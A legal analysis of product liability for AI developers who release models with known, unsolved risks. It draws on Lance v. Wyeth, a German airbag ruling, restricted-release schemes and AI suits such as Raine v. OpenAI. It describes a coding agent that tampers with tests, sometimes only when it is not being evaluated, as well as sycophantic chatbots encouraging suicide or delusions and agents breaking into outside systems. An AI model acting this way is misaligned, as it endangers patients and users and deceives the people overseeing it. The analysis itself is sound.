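Even if a developer has taken every worthwhile precaution, an injured person can argue that it should not have released the product with the danger that remained. Courts in Pennsylvania and Germany have both accepted that a manufacturer can be at fault for such a release. The Pennsylvania case concerned a prescription drug, a kind of product that American courts protect unusually well from liability. The German case concerned a carmaker that thought it had already fixed the problem.

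### A drug that no warning could make safe

In the mid-1990s Wyeth sold two related appetite suppressants, Pondimin and Redux. The FDA approved Redux in April 1996 and required a prominent warning about pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). Sales of both drugs ended in September 1997, after reports of heart-valve disease.

Catherine Lance took Redux for several months in 1997. In 2004 doctors diagnosed her with pulmonary hypertension, and she died within a month. Her mother sued Wyeth for negligence but expressly made no complaint about the label. She argued that Redux was too dangerous for anyone to take, so no warning would have been enough and Wyeth should have kept it off the market.

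Wyeth replied that Pennsylvania law allowed claims against a drug manufacturer only for impurities or inadequate warnings. It relied on comment k, the FDA's approval and the role of doctors in deciding what to prescribe. It also argued, as the manufacturers in *Brown* had, that a drug cannot have a safer design. The trial judge agreed. An intermediate court then let the mother sue over the drug's design, but not over Wyeth's decisions to sell it and keep selling it.

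The state's highest court allowed both claims by four votes to two. Writing for the majority, Justice Saylor, in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), described a manufacturer's duty of care as a continuum:

- warning people of the product's dangers
- giving a stronger warning, if the known risks justify it
- not selling the product, or ceasing to sell it, once the company knows or should know that its risks mean nobody should use it

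Wyeth sought immunity at the most severe end of this range. The majority thought comment k did not support that, because the comment assumes a product is useful to somebody and limits only strict liability, not negligence. FDA approval could be evidence that Wyeth had taken care, but it did not excuse a lack of care. Wyeth also could not use the prescribing doctors' role as a defense, since doctors cannot protect patients from a danger the company has not disclosed.

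Saylor also answered the argument that no safer design existed by suggesting that a claimant might point to other medicines or treatments patients could have used. The clinic's patient could likewise compare the coding agent with a programmer working by hand, without having to find an agent that lacks the tendency to tamper.

A developer would emphasize the decision's limits. Wyeth had asked for judgment even if the mother's allegations were true, so the court assumed they were and never found that Redux was too dangerous to sell. Wyeth had also pleaded the state of the art, but Saylor left that defense for later because the mother disputed what the state of the art had been.

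The duty not to sell also has a high threshold. In *Owens v. Wyeth* (2014), a short order sending another suit against the company back for reconsideration, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania repeated that the rule concerns a drug so dangerous that nobody should take it. A coding agent that can safely build a photo gallery is not that dangerous, so the clinic's patient would have to persuade a court to apply the same reasoning to one use of an otherwise worthwhile product.

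Bexis (2014), a legal blogger sympathetic to drug companies, had described claims like the mother's as "frontal assaults on FDA drug approval decisions". It is reasonable to worry that a jury that hears one sad case will overrule an agency that studied the whole population. This objection is much weaker for AI, because no agency decided that the coding agent was safe enough to sell.

Wyeth also warned that liability would discourage new medicines. The majority wanted evidence of this, and noted that Wyeth complained of the cost of developing drugs without mentioning patents, which keep competitors away for up to twenty years. A company that wants judges to reduce an existing duty has to show that the public would benefit, and Saylor thought legislatures were better placed to decide such questions. A Pennsylvania court would probably give the same answer to an AI developer that asked for immunity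 because its work is valuable.

### A carmaker that thought it had fixed the problem

On April 24, 2003, two side airbags went off in a BMW sedan that had not crashed. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved edge of the road, and that the airbags injured his carotid artery and led to a stroke. The lower court rejected his claim. Hard knocks to the underside of the car had caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash, and the court accepted that the state of the art offered no way to prevent such errors.

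The Bundesgerichtshof's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, overturned that ruling. The judges set out three questions, in this order:

1. Could the manufacturer have designed the danger out, by measures that were technically possible and reasonable in cost?
2. If not, do the product's benefits justify selling it at all, given how serious, extensive and likely the harm is?
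3. If they do, what must the manufacturer tell users about the danger that remains?

The judges defined what is possible fairly strictly. A manufacturer has to use the latest science and technology even if the rest of its industry does not. But a safer design counts only once it is ready for mass production, not while it is still being designed or tested. Failing to use a new training method that has worked only in a small experiment would therefore not count against an AI developer, but failing to lock the test files would, because any developer could do that immediately.

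Cost matters, but a manufacturer must spend more when lives are at stake than when only property is. In the BMW case, an expert said that ultrasonic sensors around the car could check, before the airbags fired, whether anything had touched it. The lower court called such measures expensive and beyond the state of the art. The Bundesgerichtshof found this contradictory, since a measure that is technically possible cannot be beyond the state of the art. It suspected that the lower court had confused what engineers could do with what carmakers usually did.

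The case is especially relevant to AI because BMW had already tried to fix the problem. In May 1999 it recalled the previous model to change the airbag software, because the side airbags could go off by mistake. It fitted the new model with a further developed system and believed the danger was gone. The lower court held that BMW could not have known about the remaining danger. The higher court disagreed, because BMW had known about the general risk of its design. A manufacturer that wrongly believes it has fixed a known danger cannot claim the development-risks defense.

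AI developers are often in this position. Suppose a developer finds test tampering in one model, changes the training, sees a low rate of tampering in its own evaluations and releases the next model as fixed. If the new model tampers less only when it detects an evaluation, the developer has made the same kind of mistake as BMW. The developer may honestly believe it fixed the problem, but the risk would still count as known, not undiscovered.

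The judges returned the case to the lower court without finding BMW liable. The lower court had to establish what was technically possible, whether BMW should have sold the car with those airbags, and whether it should have warned drivers. German courts use the same standards in ordinary fault-based claims, so the three questions should remain useful under the EU's new directive.

In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer has to stop selling a product only if nobody should use it. The German test is stricter because judges weigh the product's risks against its benefits even when some people gain from it. Under that test, the manufacturer must also decide whether the product is acceptable to sell before considering how to warn about it, so an accurate warning cannot justify selling an unacceptable product.

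### Thalidomide's return

A company can sell a product only to people who will use it under certain conditions, which is stricter than a strong warning but less strict than not selling it at all. The best-known example is thalidomide, whose effects on unborn children had led European governments to rethink product liability. In July 1998 the FDA approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer. The drug was still just as dangerous to a fetus, and nobody had found a way to change that.

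The FDA therefore restricted who could prescribe, dispense and take the drug. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and pharmacists could supply only four weeks' treatment at a time. Weaker controls had failed in Brazil, where doctors kept prescribing thalidomide for leprosy and babies were still born with the same injuries long after the original scandal.

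These rules protect someone who cannot read a label or refuse the drug. The clinic's patient is in a similar position, and a developer could offer similar protection by accepting medical projects only from registered customers who agree to have the finished program independently checked. If a customer stopped having the checks done, the developer could end its access.

The comparison is imperfect because a pregnancy test identifies fairly reliably who is at risk, while a developer may not know that a file called "calculator" is for a hospital. But the restriction can still be worthwhile if the developer misses some medical projects, and a customer that hid the purpose of its work would bear much more of the blame for an injury.

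AI companies already release some models this way. Ramakrishnan describes how OpenAI published only the smallest version of a language model in February 2019 and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. More recently, Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected organizations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. It also launched Claude Fable 5 with a rule routing questions on certain sensitive topics to a less capable model. A company that can treat cybersecurity questions differently from others would struggle to explain why it could not do the same for software that calculates drug doses.

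### A warning the patient never sees

The Bundesgerichtshof required warnings so that users could decide for themselves whether a product is worth its risks and protect themselves as far as possible. A warning to the programmer gives the clinic's patient no choice, because the patient never sees it.

The warning can still protect the patient if it is specific enough to meet comment k's warning condition and the programmer acts on it. But even a precise warning fails if it reaches the programmer but not the clinic's staff, when only the staff can notice that a dose looks wrong.

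If the developer gave no useful warning, the patient must prove that a useful warning would have prevented the overdose. The German judges made this easier by allowing courts to presume that people would have heeded a clear and plausible warning, unless the facts suggest otherwise. That presumption would help the clinic's patient, because a programmer who heeded the warning could have prevented the injury in a few minutes. It would help less if the clinic had a record of ignoring warnings about its other software.

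### Whether to release the agent for medical work

Even with the monitor in the earlier example, $400,000 of expected harm a year remained across 1 million hard tasks. That is 40 cents a task, or one $1 million injury every two and a half years. If the agent saves $20 of working time on each task, the benefit is $20 million a year. A court that weighed the product as a whole would almost certainly conclude that the developer could release it.

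But the harm may be concentrated in a few kinds of work. Suppose that 10,000 of the tasks involve medical software and cause $300,000 of the $400,000. Each medical task then causes $30 of expected harm, more than the $20 it saves, while each of the other tasks causes about 10 cents.

The developer could warn the programmers. If half of them read the warning, half of those tell the clinic, and 80% of those clinics check the doses, the warning prevents 20% of the harm (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). Or the developer could accept medical work only from customers who pay for an independent check. Suppose the check costs $5 a task and prevents 80% of the harm.

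| Decision about medical tasks | Benefit | Remaining harm | Cost of checks | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without conditions | $200,000 | $300,000 | $0 | −$100,000 |
| Release with a warning | $200,000 | $240,000 | $0 | −$40,000 |
| Refuse medical tasks | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Require independent checks | $200,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | +$90,000 |

On these invented figures, the developer should require the checks for medical work, and refuse the work if it cannot require them. A warning alone is not enough, even though the agent as a whole is very valuable. This holds whether or not anyone can remove the tendency to tamper.

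If medical tasks caused less than $200,000 of harm, their benefits would exceed the harm even without a warning. The checks would still be worth requiring if the harm were more than $62,500, because they would prevent more harm than the $50,000 they cost. To make these comparisons, a developer needs to know not only the agent's overall tampering rate but also what customers use the agent for and how often its errors reach patients.

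A court might not accept a calculation that simply subtracts the harm of an overdose from the value of working time saved, because the patient suffers the harm while the programmer's employer gets most of the benefit. The German rule that manufacturers must do more to protect life than property partly accounts for this. Assigning a higher value to each injury would also partly account for it, and would make unrestricted release look even worse.

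### Developers that stopped or delayed their own work

Two decisions in September and October 2026 make it harder for a developer to argue that holding back is unrealistic in such a competitive industry. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff and then to release.

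On October 9, Anthropic reported a comparable decision in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Both companies interrupted their own work because of what their models had done. But OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days, and both decisions concerned training and internal testing, not products that customers were paying for. They show that a developer can stop for a while, but don't establish that it could afford to give up a large market. Refusing medical projects while still selling the agent for everything else would cost much less than giving up such a market.

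A claimant may be able to use such decisions in court. American judges generally do not let a claimant prove carelessness by showing that the defendant became more careful after an accident. But under the Pennsylvania evidence rule that Saylor quotes, a claimant may use later precautions to prove that precautions were feasible, if the defendant disputes this. If a developer told a jury that it could not have restricted its model, the claimant could offer its later restrictions as evidence that it could have.

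The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats not releasing a model as a normal option. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code to help developers comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks they would accept from their most advanced models. If a model's risks are not acceptable, the developer must reduce them before going ahead and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or not release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

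The order of decisions is close to the German judges', since the developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable before it proceeds. But the developer writes its own criteria, and the code concerns very large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI, so it would not cover one clinic's dose calculator. The code is more useful to the patient as evidence that major developers have agreed that an unsolved risk can be a reason not to release.

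### Whether negligence law can judge a release

Courts could enforce this kind of decision in two ways. Under negligence law, a jury decides after an injury whether the release was reasonable. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm either way, so it has a reason to make its own calculation before release. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about which would work better for AI.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that negligence law mostly ignores the decision to release an AI system. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court considers whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

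Weil considers this a serious gap because alignment is unsolved. The best available practices may not be good enough, and the responsible choice may be to wait until they improve. Weil would therefore treat developing frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, as an "abnormally dangerous activity" for which people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In the example, a developer that had to pay $30 for each medical task would soon stop accepting such tasks without checks, even if no court ordered it to.

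This approach has historical support. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that courts made product liability strict partly because injured people found carelessness hard to prove, and argues that liability without proof of fault remains a viable path for AI.

Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's account of negligence. One can describe releasing a model with a large residual risk either as doing too much of a dangerous activity or as doing it carelessly, and jurors are unlikely to care which. Under California's standard instructions, they simply decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance* as proof that courts do judge whether a company should have sold a product at all.

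*Lance* partly supports this. It shows that a negligence claim can sometimes challenge the decision to sell a product, but the drug in that case was useless as well as dangerous. Most AI models are useful, and judges are reluctant to condemn a whole useful activity. As Ramakrishnan acknowledges, the American Law Institute's commentary allows a judge to rule that a manufacturer had no duty of care when the complaint is that it made the product at all, which ends the case before a jury hears it.

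Ramakrishnan even wants judges to dismiss some AI cases early, to protect the benefits of useful models. This is a problem for the argument for negligence liability, because a judge impressed by those benefits could dismiss the clinic patient's case too. The patient would do better to claim only that the developer should not have offered this coding agent for medical software without independent checks. A court could accept that claim without condemning coding agents in general.

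Negligence law would also leave some injured people without compensation. In the example, the nonmedical tasks still cause $100,000 of expected harm a year, and releasing the agent for them is plainly reasonable. If the developer had taken every worthwhile precaution, a person injured by one of those tasks would lose a negligence case. Under strict liability the developer would pay, and each nonmedical task would cost about 10 cents more.

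### The benefits that strict liability might suppress

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it could suppress benefits that developers are not paid for. Suppose a medical task is worth $20 to a clinic and $30 to its patients, who are treated sooner. The total benefit of $50 exceeds the expected harm of $30, but the clinic will pay no more than $20 for the task. A developer that had to pay $30 in damages would refuse the work, and the net benefit would be lost.

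Ramakrishnan gives a similar example in which people ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. A developer that is liable only for unjustified answers has less reason to do so.

Weil expects liability to slow developers only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. Ramakrishnan reports that Weil would have governments subsidize AI work that benefits people who do not pay for it, but replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's choice about a particular answer. The developer would receive the subsidy whether or not the model answered the question about doses, but would owe damages only if the model answered.

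That reply is convincing for a chatbot that handles millions of different questions. It is weaker for a recognizable line of business such as medical software, where a government or a hospital could pay for the benefit to patients. It also does not explain why the person who takes the overdose should bear the harm when the benefits go to others.

Strict liability has another problem when the possible damage exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Either would bankrupt the company, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence it has some reason to do so, because a jury might not hold it liable if it took more care.

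Weil recognizes the problem and proposes punitive damages for near misses. If a model causes a small injury in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk as well as the injury. How well this works depends on how common such injuries are relative to catastrophes. If 1,000 occur for every catastrophe, the damages can cover a loss 1,000 times as large as any company could insure. If only ten occur, the damages do little to solve the problem.

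Weil's proposal might not help the clinic's patient in any case. Courts have generally refused to treat the sale of dangerous things, including guns, as abnormally dangerous, and the Restatement (Third) excludes activities in common use. In reply to a critic, Weil quotes an earlier paper's argument that training and deploying frontier models is not common because it needs so much computing power. But the activity must also create a highly significant risk even when developers take reasonable care. A coding agent that injures someone once in 2.5 million hard tasks seems far less dangerous than dynamite, though some future model may not be.

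Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to apply existing tort law to AI because nobody has settled what good practice in AI is. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to his argument for a federal ban on state AI rules. Frazier's point about tort law applies to some new risks, but even without a settled industry practice, a jury can see that someone should check a dose calculator independently.

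*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* mentions a compromise in which the government would certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would be protected from most lawsuits, and other developers would be strictly liable. Like the American vaccine program, this would protect companies in return for outside review. Without a compensation fund, however, people injured by a certified system could still go unpaid.

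### Treating a malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Even if negligence law can cover the decision to release, the patient has to prove that the developer was careless, which may take expensive experts and years of argument over internal documents. Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model has clearly malfunctioned, the judge should let the jury find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find for the patient unless the developer proved that it had been careful.

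Courts already reason this way about some accidents. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only when someone is careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction for AI: the model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of other people.

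Altering the tests on a dose calculator fits the second definition well, because neither programmers nor patients expect an agent to falsify the evidence that its work is safe. An honest mistake in a difficult formula might not fit. Ramakrishnan similarly distinguishes between a medical chatbot inventing plainly false information and one suggesting a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

One objection is that claimants who need less evidence will uncover less, so the public will learn less about how developers work. Ramakrishnan thinks claimants would still investigate, since proof of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. It would also be unfair to make an injured person pay for an inquiry mainly because the results would be useful to others.

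A developer with a known risk that nobody can eliminate would object that its model sometimes malfunctions however careful the developer is. This objection is weaker the more injuries care can prevent. Suppose half of developers use the monitor from the earlier example, the other half carelessly leave it out, and all have the same number of customers. Each developer with the monitor causes 0.4 injuries a year and each one without it causes two, so about 83% of injuries (2 ÷ 2.4) come from careless developers, which makes a malfunction good evidence of carelessness.

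Now suppose the only worthwhile precaution is a cheap monitor that prevents 10% of the harm. Each careful developer then causes 1.8 injuries a year, and careless developers' share of the injuries falls to about 53% (2 ÷ 3.8). The malfunction is now very weak evidence that a particular developer left out the monitor. Letting the jury infer carelessness from it would bring the law close to strict liability, and the stronger version of the proposal would bring it closer still.

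But omitting a precaution is only one possible fault. As Ramakrishnan points out, a serious malfunction suggests either that the developer failed to detect a significant risk or that it knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The developer of the coding agent had measured the tampering, so it knew of the risk. The jury would then have to decide whether releasing the agent for medical work was reasonable, and it could learn very little about that from a 2% rate averaged over all hard tasks.

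## Raine v. OpenAI: what AI developers have argued in court

The early injury suits against AI developers mostly concern chatbots that talked with distressed people, not agents that altered test files, but they are still the best evidence of how developers defend themselves. In the best-known suit, Raine v. OpenAI, the company argues that it tested its model well and that the user's death had other causes. In its reported arguments, OpenAI does not claim that nobody knows how to solve the underlying alignment problem.

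### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and guided him. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn. Whether anyone could have built a safer chatbot matters mainly to the two design claims.

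The family also criticizes OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, the family alleges that Altman moved the launch to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by one day, which left one week for safety evaluation that was planned to take months. The family also alleges that he overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Many of the other plaintiffs suing OpenAI make similar allegations.

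### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. The company called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it, Insurance Journal reports. According to the filing, Raine had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

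Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists several defenses besides causation:

- **Misuse.** Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes the filing's reference to "unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".
- **Comparative fault**, which asks the court to divide responsibility among everyone who contributed to the injury.
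- **Section 230**, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit questions about self-harm. Users must also accept that they use ChatGPT at their "sole risk", according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

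Some of OpenAI's arguments could help the family. If ChatGPT sent Raine to crisis resources more than 100 times, it had detected signs of danger each time, and a jury may wonder why the conversations continued. The ban on questions about self-harm shows that OpenAI expected some users to ask them, so it would be hard to call such use unforeseeable. Raine's parents say he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as creating a character. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

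OpenAI comes closest to a state-of-the-art defense when it argues that it acted with care. Ramakrishnan quotes its statement that it did "thorough testing, including state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" before releasing GPT-4o, and that the model passed. OpenAI added that it had taken reasonable steps, such as building in safeguards, testing each model before and after release, and updating the model based on the results.

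Here "state-of-the-art" describes the quality of the tests. OpenAI was not claiming that no safer chatbot was possible, and none of the reported defenses relies on the danger being unavoidable. Even if the answer briefly mentions the limits of technology elsewhere, that would not mean OpenAI had built its case on them, because defendants often list defenses in a line or two just to keep them available.

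Ramakrishnan's 2026 article lists *Raine* among the pending and recent suits without giving an outcome. Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Claims for mental distress alone may fail even without a state-of-the-art defense, because negligence law compensates purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

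### Good testing and an unsolved problem

A developer that says its testing was as good as any is defending its own conduct. It can argue that it looked for the danger with the best available methods, found nothing alarming and so had no reason to hold the model back. In effect, it is saying that it, at least, had not discovered the risk. The claimant can reply that the tests were too short, too easy or aimed at the wrong thing.

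A developer that says nobody can solve the problem relies on the limits of science for its defense. The quality of its testing then matters little, because better tests would only have confirmed what it already knew. But the developer has also admitted that it released a model with a known risk, and the claimant will ask why it did so, whom it warned and what restrictions it imposed.

Lawyers may plead the state-of-the-art and development-risk defenses in the same case, but the two are hard to reconcile. If GPT-4o passed the best tests, OpenAI can say it did not expect the model to encourage a suicidal teenager. But if every chatbot is known to do this occasionally, passing the tests is weak evidence that GPT-4o would not, and OpenAI should have known that it might.

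Passing a safety test may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer simulates 1,000 conversations with distressed users and sees no dangerous reply. A model that gives one dangerous reply per 1,000 such conversations would pass this test about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), yet give about 1,000 dangerous replies in a million real ones. The developer would need about 3,000 simulated conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it could easily have run 3,000 but stopped at 1,000 to meet a launch date, its claim that it tested well is weak, whatever its competitors did.

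The coding agent's developer in the clinic example cannot use OpenAI's argument in the same form, because its tests found that the agent tampered with 2% of hard tasks. The developer can say that it investigated carefully, but not that the results gave it no reason to worry. It would have to defend how it responded to those results, which would bring it closer to the argument that OpenAI did not make.

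OpenAI could raise the limits of technology under California's risk-utility test. The state's standard jury instruction provides that if the family proves ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, OpenAI must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. One factor is whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and OpenAI could call experts to testify that no training method makes a chatbot completely reliable with suicidal users.

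That evidence would address only part of the test, and the family could propose safer designs that require no advance in alignment. After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and alerts for when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI could still argue that these were not ready when it released GPT-4o, but it would struggle to argue that they were beyond the technology of the time. They don't require the model's replies to be perfect, just as locking the clinic's test files doesn't require fixing the agent's tendency to cheat.

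### Why developers have not pleaded impossibility

In each lawsuit Ramakrishnan found over dangerously misaligned behavior, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. None had pleaded that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

One reason may be punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Under the Restatement (Second), jurors can award them for "reckless indifference to the rights of others", and Ramakrishnan cites a leading treatise that describes the modern standard as including conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. A claimant usually has to search a company's internal documents for evidence that it knew of a risk, but a developer that pleads a known but unsolved problem supplies that evidence itself. Ramakrishnan also doubts that jurors would sympathize with a company that released a dangerous model because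 it could not make it safe.

The danger of this plea depends on what else the developer can show. If the developer had already published the 2% figure, told customers to lock their test files and refused medical projects, admitting that it knew of the problem would do it little harm, and it would have a good answer to the charge of indifference. The plea is most dangerous for a developer that knew of the problem, sold the product for every purpose and told its customers little.

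The finding leaves open whether the defense would succeed, because no judge or jury in these cases had been asked to accept it. Suits against AI developers are also recent, and some end before anyone has to prove anything. The chatbot cases may be poor ones for raising the defense, since the plaintiffs can point to obvious precautions. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that fails to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of a user's distress.

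OpenAI has made a related argument in a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This argument is about whether OpenAI could predict the gunman's actions, not whether it could predict or prevent ChatGPT's behavior, so it is not an exception to Ramakrishnan's finding.

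A 2025 California statute prohibits defendants from arguing, as a defense to civil liability, that an AI system acted on its own. A developer could still try to argue that no available precaution would have worked, since that claim is about the developer's options rather than the model's independence, but a judge might be suspicious if the two arguments sounded alike.

### A chatbot as a product

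*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the main decision so far on whether strict product liability can apply to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her core allegation, according to George Mason University (2026), was that personalized content from a Character.AI chatbot contributed to his decision to end his life.

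In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia complained of defects in the app itself rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The distinction matters because strict product liability does not ordinarily apply to services, and the Constitution protects speech. It would probably be less of an obstacle for the clinic's patient, who complains of altered files and wrong doses rather than ideas.

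On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective or caused the death. In July 2025 the judge refused to certify the decision for an early appeal. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

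The settlement left the product ruling as one trial judge's view, which other courts may follow or ignore, and no jury in *Garcia* decided whether a safer chatbot was possible or what it would have looked like. The settlement is also poor evidence of how strong the state-of-the-art defense was. A company with a weak defense has reason to settle, but so does a company with a strong one that would rather not argue it in front of a dead child's parents.

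### Florida's case about what OpenAI knew

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman in state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive and unfair trade practices and a public nuisance, meaning harm to the community at large. The state asks the court to stop the practices and hold Altman personally liable for reckless and willful conduct.

Florida says OpenAI and Altman released ChatGPT carelessly "despite knowing the danger", to win the AI race and make fortunes. It blames ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicides and making children dependent on it. Florida names Altman as a defendant because it alleges he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and chose which features to put into production. The state would have to prove all of these allegations.

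Much of the complaint is about advertising. Florida points to campaigns that showed ChatGPT running a 2,000-acre farm and helping a family tamale business, and to social media posts about managing health. It alleges that these did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors on about 45% of questions about world events. That figure covers several companies' products, so it does not measure ChatGPT's own reliability.

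Arguing that nobody can make a chatbot fully reliable at least suggests, in an injury suit, that the developer did not neglect a fix. In a deceptive advertising suit, however, the same argument supports the state's case, because a company that knows a flaw is incurable has more reason to mention it in its advertisements. The terms of use that OpenAI cited in *Raine* have the same drawback, since they tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. OpenAI can argue that the terms disclosed the problem, but Florida can answer that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT with confidence while leaving its doubts to the small print.

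The coding agent's developer could face a similar claim even if nobody had been hurt. If it advertised the agent as software that "gets the job done" while its own tests showed tampering in one out of 50 hard tasks, a state could call the advertisement deceptive. The developer could correct the advertisement without a breakthrough in alignment.

### How far chatbot cases apply to reward hacking

None of these suits has produced a finding that reward hacking injured someone. The connection to reward hacking is closest for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. If a model validates a dangerous belief because validation scored well in training, it has exploited a flaw in how its replies were graded, which fits the definition of reward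 hacking.

But a chatbot can also flatter people because its developer told it to. In Ramakrishnan's example, a claimant blames the developer's standing instructions to the model, called the system prompt, for putting great weight on pleasing the user. A developer can delete an instruction in minutes, so it could not claim that the resulting behavior was impossible to fix. Before a court could assess a state-of-the-art defense, the claimant and the developer would have to establish which of these causes led to the flattery.

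Causation is also harder to prove in the suicide cases than in the clinic example. OpenAI can point to Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and to the people who, by his account, ignored him. The clinic's patient received an overdose because a program calculated the wrong dose, so the developer could blame the programmer or the clinic but not the patient's history.

Two other suits resemble the clinic case more closely. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. As with the dose calculator, the alleged harm came from bad work on a medical task. But the schedule could have been an ordinary mistake, and nothing reported about the claim suggests that the model was gaming a grader.

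The other is a suit that First County Bank filed against OpenAI in December 2025. The bank alleges that a chatbot confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. Like the clinic's patient, the mother was not using the AI herself. OpenAI cannot argue that she accepted its terms or misused its product, so its defense would have to rest more on the care it took.

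### Agents that entered outside systems

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems raise the question of unsolved alignment more directly, because the models did things nobody had asked them to do. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its models' attack on Hugging Face. Axios takes the request as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws, but it is not a lawsuit or a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

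Internal documents could show how much OpenAI knew before the attack. If they confirm Rogero's account that the company already knew its models were exploiting an internal system, OpenAI could not easily describe the later attack as an undiscovered risk. It might still argue that nobody knew how to train models not to exploit systems this way, but investigators would ask why the models had internet access.

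A company in Hugging Face's position could find it harder to sue than a grieving family, for reasons unrelated to the state of the art. Product liability generally covers products that have been sold or distributed, and OpenAI was still using these models internally. Negligence covers internal use, but usually not purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a database without damaging anything, but the owner still has to spend heavily on investigation and protection. Existing tort law offers the owner no remedy. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could create one by borrowing from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

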